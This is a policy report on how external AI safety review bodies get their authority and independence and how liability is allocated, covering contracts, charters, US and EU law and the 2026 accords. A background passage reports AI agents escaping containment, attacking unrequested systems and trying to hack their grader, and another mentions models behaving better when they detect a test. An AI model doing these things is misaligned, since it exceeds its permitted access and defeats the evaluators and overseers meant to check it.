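# Authority, independence and liability of external AI safety review bodies

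## What external AI safety review bodies are, and the legal terms they depend on

An external AI safety review body is an organisation or panel that examines an AI developer's models, safeguards or safety decisions from outside the developer's chain of command. In late 2026 most such bodies are small nonprofits, though consulting firms and government offices also do this work. They may test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or check whether a company follows its published safety policy. They then reach a judgement, such as that the model is safe enough to release or that the training run (the long computation that produces a model) should stop.

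A reviewer's judgement has no fixed legal force. Suppose a reviewer tells a developer that a model's safeguards against hacking are too weak, and the developer releases the model anyway. The release is a breach if the reviewer's contract makes release conditional on its approval, but not if the contract gives it only a right to comment. Now suppose the reviewer approves the model, and the model then breaks into a hospital's network. Whether the hospital can get compensation from the reviewer depends on whether the law finds that the reviewer owed a duty to a hospital it had never dealt with.

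Reviewers will sometimes be wrong even when they do good work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models recognise a test and behave better during it. Mandates should therefore provide for errors.

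Developers' public statements do not settle who is responsible for those errors. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, hired its first embedded reviewers in September 2026, it stated in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This statement does not address what the reviewers themselves would owe to someone harmed by a model.

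### Four kinds of review body

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems, but are employed by another organization. Anthropic's first came from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually gets access to the model when it is nearly finished. In October, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models, began work on similar terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

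Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a standard and issue a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the job as rigorous third-party verification of safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models, come close to this. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private reviewer that a government has designated or licensed for such work. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed the idea in June 2025, and California enacted a version of it in September 2026 (CNBC, 2026).

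METR appears in both of the last two paragraphs because the labels describe types of engagement, and one organisation can take on several. A mandate that only names a respected reviewer therefore does not specify what the reviewer is there to do.

Government institutes, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, employ their own testers. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Although the reviewer is the state, its access under these agreements depends on the companies' consent.

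The fourth kind, the standing board, is a panel with named members and a continuing remit. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set one up in 2018 to advise it on the ethics of its AI products. In June 2022, nine members resigned after Axon announced a Taser-armed drone meant to stop school shootings, weeks after a majority of the board had advised against even a limited trial with police. A board for frontier AI may follow. President Trump has mentioned a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not name its members or explain how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

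A committee of the developer's own directors differs from all four, and the best-known example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Its members may be independent of the company's managers, but they are part of its governing structure, and directors owe their duties to the organisation they govern. OpenAI has nonetheless given the committee authority to delay a model's release. Many outside reviewers have less authority than that, so whether a body is inside or outside the company tells us little about its power.

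### The legal terms

A review body has advisory power when the developer may lawfully disregard its opinion. It has binding power when disregarding its opinion would breach a contract or break the law. For example, a family that moves into a new house after the building inspector has refused the certificate breaks the law, even if the house is sound. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government agency with binding power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

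A comply-or-explain rule lies between the two. The developer must follow the advice or give written reasons for not doing so. It keeps the decision, but its reasons form a record that a regulator or a court may later read.

Other terms concern what a reviewer owes, and to whom. A fiduciary must by law act loyally and carefully in the interests of a defined beneficiary. For example, an aunt who holds money in trust for her nephew may not secretly lend it to her own shop, even at a fair rate of interest. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care, and someone who breaches it can be liable for the resulting loss. Drivers owe this duty to pedestrians, but they don't have to put pedestrians' interests ahead of their own. A driver who kept a proper lookout and still hit someone has not breached the duty merely because the accident happened, and a reviewer who tested competently and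 still missed a dangerous behaviour could argue the same.

Then there is the money. Four terms govern who bears the cost when a reviewer has been careless, and people often mix them up.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's legal costs or damages. A homeowner gives one when he asks a friend to fell a tree and promises to cover the bill if it damages the neighbour's fence. Exculpation is a contract term that removes or caps what one party can claim from the other, such as a clause in a gym membership form limiting a member's claim for a stolen phone. Insurance is a promise to cover such losses, bought from a company in that business. A motorist pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays for the car she dents. Immunity is protection from suit given by law, and it binds people who never signed anything. Many places have a "Good Samaritan" law, for example, under which a man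 cannot successfully sue a passer-by who cracked his rib through an honest mistake while restarting his heart.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A reviewer carelessly approves a model that destroys a hospital's records, costing the hospital $10 million. The example assumes that a court would hold the reviewer liable for the full loss, which is a large assumption in practice, and that the reviewer can pay.

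| Protection in place | What the hospital can recover from the reviewer | Who finally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | The reviewer |
| Indemnity from the developer | $10 million | The developer, provided it is solvent |
| Exculpation clause in the contract between developer and reviewer | $10 million | The reviewer, since the clause limits only the developer's own claims |
| Insurance with a $4 million limit | $10 million | The insurer for $4 million, the reviewer for $6 million |
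| Immunity by statute | Nothing | The hospital, unless it can recover from the developer or someone else |

A reviewer may feel equally safe with an indemnity or an immunity, but the two affect the hospital differently. Under an indemnity, the hospital can still claim against the reviewer, and the developer reimburses the reviewer. If the developer goes bankrupt, the reviewer bears the loss. An immunity extinguishes the hospital's claim against the reviewer, so the hospital bears the $10 million loss.

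These sums are large for reviewers of the current size. CNBC reported that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, so a single $10 million judgment would have consumed nearly three-quarters of that year's contributions. METR has since announced commitments of around $71 million. A small nonprofit would understandably want protection before signing an opinion on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for auditors, meaning rules that protect a party from liability or sanction if it meets stated conditions. They would limit the protection to auditors who follow established best practice, and they want lawmakers to avoid a "liability gap", which is the situation of the hospital in the last row of the table.

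### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Brundage and colleagues observed in January that when developers gave reviewers non-public access, they usually did so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to prepare a post-mortem, and METR said it took no payment for the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct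 competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason to read his account with some care. But he conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the breach had been its own.

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The comparison makes the pledge sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors work for a regulator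 and have legal backing, while evaluators under a voluntary pledge have access only because the company allows it.

Six days later, Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

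On 29 September the idea reached the White House. Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend), in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep it from hacking other systems
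- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they reveal

Only the third layer is external review. The fourth also includes the word "independent", but it describes a committee of the company's own board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

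Putting the pledges into practice caused friction within weeks. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that legislation cover both auditing and embedded evaluators.

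### What the Accord leaves open

The third layer of the Accord is the closest thing the American industry has to a common promise of outside review, but its wording is broad enough to cover both an auditor who checks records against a standard and an evaluator who spends two weeks probing a model. The external reviewer is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, a weak control that works as designed could pass. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the signatories established no common auditor or single testing method. They undertook to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune* under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) discussed who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance, which gives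 her a commercial interest in the answer.

Anyone who turns the phrase "independent external auditor or evaluator" into a working mandate has six choices to make.

1. Where the mandate comes from. A contract, a company's charter or a statute can each create a review body, and the choice affects who can later abolish it.
2. Whether the body advises or decides, and whether a developer that rejects its advice must give reasons.
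3. Whom the body serves: the developer that engaged it, the developer's board, a regulator, or the public.
4. Who appoints the body and who pays it. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, while METR planned to use its own money.
5. What the body may see and what it may publish. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluators' access or reporting.
6. Who pays when the body is wrong. This takes in the reviewer's own liability, any indemnity, insurance or immunity that shields it, and the use a developer can make of a favourable review when someone sues the developer.

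## Where a review body's authority comes from: contract, company charter or statute

A review body's mandate may rest on a contract, a company charter or a statute. The source determines who may end the arrangement and who may go to court to save it, which matters mainly once a report goes against the developer.

### Contract

Most reviews of frontier models are done under contract. A developer and a reviewer can agree on one in weeks, fit it to a single model and change it whenever both want to, without anyone else's approval. The weakness is that a contract expires on a set date and commonly lets either side leave earlier by giving notice.

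Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for a year, then cancels her building pass in the fourth month after reading her critical draft. She can sue for the fees she lost only if the contract didn't allow this. Even then, she probably won't get back into the building, because courts rarely order people to keep working together. Members of the public who might have relied on her findings can't sue, since as a rule only the parties to a contract can enforce it. US courts make an exception where the parties clearly meant to benefit an outsider, but the contract has to state that intention.

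An unpaid reviewer has even less to sue for if the developer cuts off its access. METR took no payment for its post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach, so it would have lost no fees if OpenAI had shut its staff out halfway. Refusing the developer's money probably lets a reviewer judge more freely, but it also removes most of the financial penalty for shutting the reviewer out.

A contract can make it hard for a developer to remove a reviewer quietly, though it won't keep an unwelcome reviewer in place for long. It can limit termination to listed reasons, require 90 days' notice, oblige the developer to announce the termination publicly, and preserve the reviewer's right to report after the work stops. It can also give a regulator the right to enforce it.

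Public pledges like Amodei's and Altman's to admit embedded evaluators are weaker than contracts because they don't give any particular person a right to be let in.

### Company charter

People use "charter" for two different documents. A corporation's charter in the legal sense is the certificate it files with the state. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, changing it takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote. The "charter" that a company posts on its website for an advisory panel is usually just a policy that management wrote and can withdraw.

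On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees then signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

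Google dissolved the council in response to its own staff, before the council had reviewed anything. But the members could not contest the decision, and no shareholder or regulator had to approve it, so Google could have dissolved the council just as easily after it had condemned a product. Axon's ethics board was in much the same position. When Axon did not follow its advice on the Taser drone, the strongest step its members could take was to resign.

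A review body's mandate is harder to end if it is written into the company's charter. The nearest example among frontier developers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. The trust doesn't review models, but a charter could protect a review body in the same way. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

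Enforcement is the harder problem with a charter. If a company ignores a provision that requires outside review, normally only its shareholders and directors can sue, and many of them stand to gain from an early release. An outside reviewer named in the charter may have no standing to sue unless it also holds shares or has a contract. One remedy is to involve a public official. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about its Safety and Security Committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and so had a say over OpenAI's nonprofit parent. That committee is internal, but a developer could make a similar commitment about an external reviewer.

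### California regulates the reviewer

Only a legislature can create, amend or repeal a statute, so a developer's managers and shareholders cannot change or revoke a statutory mandate. This protects a review only if the statute requires the developer to undergo one. The two laws California enacted on 9 September 2026 place nearly all their duties on the reviewer.

The first is SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

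The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation as well, and those procedures must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, in audit reports or in required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence
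- lapses in cybersecurity

A designated organization reports once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The first report is due no sooner than twelve months after designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, no annual report will appear before 2029.

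SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. A developer can therefore drop its IVO without breaking this law. An earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies could have certified models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. The enacted law leaves designation to the agency and does not provide for certificates.

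AB 1405 sets stricter rules, but again for auditors. The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The definition would include checking compliance with a California safety statute, but would seem to exclude the work of an evaluator who tests a model's hacking ability at the developer's invitation and not to meet a state requirement.

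Registration is also weaker than a licence. The auditor pays a fee and files its business details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The agency then issues a number and publishes the information, with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The statute sets standards of competence and independence, but the agency does not have to check that an applicant meets them before registering it. Enforcement happens after registration, mostly through complaints.

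Any individual can report misconduct through the agency's website. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it instead notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

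### Laws that oblige the developer

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Under such a law, a developer may dismiss an auditor but must find another.

The most detailed American attempt is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and classifies the bigger ones by revenue and spending on AI development. A "large" developer, counting its affiliates, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

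Every large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and retain a third party each year to audit whether it complied. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier-model safety. A very large developer must also retain a licensed IVO to judge continually whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

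The two reviews can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to ask each new model ten questions to test whether it helps with biological weapons. If the developer does this and records the answers, its auditor should report full compliance, but its IVO should report that ten questions are far too few.

The IVO applies a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about through one of the routes the bill lists, such as weapons assistance, an autonomous cyberattack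 or escape from control. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model meets the standard, because they would be weighing its benefits against the risk of events that have mostly never happened.

A developer counts as very large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would need an annual auditor but not an IVO. A lab that spends heavily to build a powerful model before selling much would be in this position. The bill lets the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but gives no power to lower them.

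### Getting and losing an IVO licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it, how it will keep up with technical change, any subcontractors, and its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level.

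The rules must also set out the findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. These findings include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, methods that technology has made obsolete, and a breach of the IVO's duties under the Act. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the acceptable level, unless the IVO can show that it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrective action, and that the developer ignored it.

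That exception is worth copying into other mandates. It protects an IVO from losing its livelihood because a developer disregarded its warning, which gives the IVO a strong reason to put warnings in writing.

The bill leaves gaps in the developer's duties. The duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work, so if none is ever licensed, the duty never starts. The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose reports it dislikes, provided it retains another. A regulation could close this second gap, for instance by requiring the developer to explain the change to the Under Secretary.

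### What follows an adverse finding

The IVO sends its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't withhold an unfavourable one. The assessment must identify any deficiency and recommend corrective action. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer must file a report that includes this opinion with the Under Secretary by day 30. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to issue a supplemental report, and the developer must file its response, with the IVO's opinion on it, within 21 days of receiving that report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

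Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. They apply if the developer fails to retain an IVO, denies it access, misses a filing or makes a material misrepresentation in its post-assessment report. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, can also seek an injunction. A full year of refusing access could cost a developer $365 million. A developer that barely passed the revenue test would average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue. For one with ten times that revenue, the penalty would be about 2 percent of sales. An injunction is the more serious threat to a company of that size, because defying a court order has consequences beyond a fixed daily penalty.

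The list of violations does not include failing to carry out the corrective action. A developer could receive a finding that its safeguards are inadequate, reply on time that it intends to do nothing, file the IVO's adverse opinion with the Under Secretary, and face no penalty under this part of the bill. The bill does require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and it attaches the same daily penalty to a breach. A developer can therefore be penalized for falling short of a strict framework, but not for ignoring its IVO's criticism of a lax one. The Under Secretary's rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover this case, but the phrase appears in a list about licensing IVOs and its scope is unclear.

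### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

Only the Secretary of Commerce has the power to stop a model. An IVO that finds a model failing in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The Secretary may act without a referral and may decline to act on one.

An emergency order can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. It begins as a provisional order, which takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

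A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the bill forbids another provisional order on the same facts.

Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison. Developers could reasonably object that, except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one has followed. The bill would also restrain improvised government action, because it makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

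### From the June draft to the December position

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), limited its override of state laws to three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The review provisions changed a good deal between the draft and the July bill.

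| | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs outside review | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers need an audit; very large ones also need an IVO |
| Who does it | One licensed IVO checks both compliance and adequacy | An unlicensed auditor checks compliance; a licensed IVO checks adequacy |
| Who licenses IVOs | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
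| IVO whose warning the developer ignored | No exception from revocation | Keeps its licence if it warned and recommended adequate action |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | IVO refers it to attorneys general within seven days | IVO refers it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Duration of the review duties | Three years unless Congress renews them | No end date |
| Override of state laws | Three years | No end date |

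The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach.

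The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. As worded, this ban threatens a law like Illinois's more than California's two laws, whose duties fall mainly on auditors, though the word "new" leaves room to argue about whether the ban covers laws already in force. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that replaces the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Floor preemption would also require someone to decide whether a state requirement such as Illinois's audit is more protective than the federal audit or merely different.

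Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a Republican president still has to sign any bill they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for compulsory frameworks on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Someone drafting a mandate now can borrow the bill's well-worked clauses but should not rely on it for authority.

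A state statute can also be struck down or replaced. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how a presidential order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the President has no authority to cancel these laws himself. That may well be right, but a state can also scale back its own law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

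### The European Union's two systems

European law uses outside reviewers in two ways, and a mandate will confuse readers if it cites "the EU AI Act" without specifying which one applies.

The AI Act relies partly on notified bodies to assess high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in certain sensitive uses or in the safety functions of regulated products. A notified body is a testing organisation, usually private, that a national authority has designated and reported to the European Commission. Medical device manufacturers have dealt with such bodies for decades. To qualify, a body must show that it is competent and independent of the companies it assesses, and meet further conditions such as holding liability insurance.

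Most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit scoring, need only the provider's own internal assessment. A notified body is needed mainly for biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied the official technical standards, and for AI in products that already require outside certification. Where the law requires the body's certificate, the body has power over the provider, because a provider that stops cooperating can't get the certificate it needs to lawfully put the system on the market. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements, and the provider can appeal.

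The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence. Under the Act, if a body loses its designation, its customers' certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision, so a developer whose IVO lost its licence would immediately be without a licensed IVO.

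Notified bodies have no such role for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. External evaluation of those models is based on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the riskiest models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, and the evaluators work under ordinary contracts. Developers may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

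A developer that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still evaluate its riskiest models under the Act, but the Act does not expressly require it to use outside evaluators. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert appointed this way has much stronger authority than an evaluator the developer hired under the Code.

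### Official bodies without a statute of their own

A government mandate may not last, as the case of the US Cyber Safety Review Board shows. President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021 to investigate major hacking incidents, much as air-crash investigators examine accidents. The Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year under a general power to form advisory committees, with members from government agencies and private companies. The board could not compel evidence, so it depended on the cooperation of the companies it examined.

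It nonetheless did the kind of work we would want from an AI review body. In a severe 2024 report, it found that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials. By the end of that year it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's, citing misuse of resources. The Salt Typhoon investigation stopped without a report. Because the order covered every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone meant to punish the board for its findings. The department could dismiss the members with a single memorandum because Congress had not written the board into law, fixed its members' terms or limited the grounds for dismissing them.

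The same test applies to the AI safety oversight committee that Trump has mentioned and to parts of the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary appoints the licensing official, who has no fixed term. If a public reviewer is meant to outlast a change of government, the statute itself should establish the body, set its members' terms and define the grounds for removing them.

### Source, enforcer and exit

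| Source of the mandate | Who can enforce it | How it ends, or how the developer escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer and the reviewer, plus any outsider the contract clearly names | Expiry, notice, or breach at the price of damages |
| Company policy or announcement (Google's council) | Usually nobody | Management withdraws it |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders and directors, or a public official if the company has made commitments to one | The directors and the required majority of shareholders amend it |
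| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The Government Operations Agency, against reviewers; the Attorney General on referral under AB 1405 | The developer declines to hire an IVO; the agency removes the reviewer |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | The developer stays below the thresholds or changes its IVO; Congress repeals the law |
| EU notified body | National authorities, which can keep an uncertified system off the market | The provider keeps the system out of the EU, or qualifies for self-assessment |
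| EU Code of Practice | The Commission, through the AI Act's underlying duties | The developer declines to sign or uses one of the Code's exceptions, but the Act still applies |
| Executive order or department decision (Cyber Safety Review Board) | The officials who created it | The same officials, or their successors, dismiss the members |

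## Whether the body advises or decides

A review body's power depends on what the developer is required to do once the body has given its opinion, rather than on the source of the body's authority. California used a statute to set up reviewers whom developers may ignore, while an ordinary contract can let a reviewer stop a release. The wording of these requirements can create five degrees of power.

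| Degree of power | Wording that creates it | What the developer may still lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Private comment | "The reviewer shall deliver its comments to the developer in confidence." | Ignore them and tell nobody |
| Published opinion | "The reviewer may publish its conclusions 30 days after delivering them." | Ignore them in full public view |
| Comply or explain | "Within 14 days the developer shall adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing." | Refuse, with reasons |
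| Required approval | "The developer shall not release the model until the reviewer has approved the release in writing." | Change the model and apply again, or do anything the clause leaves out, such as using the model internally |
| Power to halt | "On written notice from the reviewer, the developer shall suspend the activity named in the notice." | Carry on with everything else, and contest the notice if the mandate allows it |

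Drafters easily choose wording that sounds stronger than it is. For example, a duty to "give due consideration" to a reviewer's findings leaves the reviewer with no more power than commenting privately would, because outsiders cannot tell whether an executive considered the report or never read it.

A comply-or-explain rule can be nearly as weak, since the recipient can satisfy it by saying only that it disagrees. American transport law requires more. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none, and must explain any refusal. An AI mandate could copy this requirement and also require a named executive to sign the response.

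Required approval and a power to halt both bind the developer. They differ mainly in what happens when the reviewer says nothing. A developer that needs approval has to wait, so delay costs it money, whereas under a power to halt it may carry on until it receives a notice, which leaves the public exposed if the reviewer is slow. Some contracts treat silence as consent after a set period, say 30 days. This effectively turns the approval requirement into a power to halt that expires when the period ends.

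The developer may also be able to avoid a contractual approval requirement by ending the agreement and then releasing the model. The approval clause should therefore survive termination for any model already under review.

### Institutional review boards can refuse

Under the US federal regulations known as the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) must review and approve a covered study of human subjects before it starts. The board has at least five members and usually sits inside a university or hospital, though at least one member must have no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it (45 CFR 46.109). If it disapproves a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

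Under Section 46.112, university officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. Section 46.113 also lets the board halt a study by suspending or terminating its approval when researchers depart from the board's requirements, or when the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The board must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, the institution and the head of the federal department concerned.

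Boards seldom reject a study outright. They usually ask for changes, and researchers agree to them because the board has the power to refuse. An AI safety reviewer that could only approve or reject a release would be unable to ask for changes, and might approve a release with a moderate problem because blocking it entirely seemed excessive.

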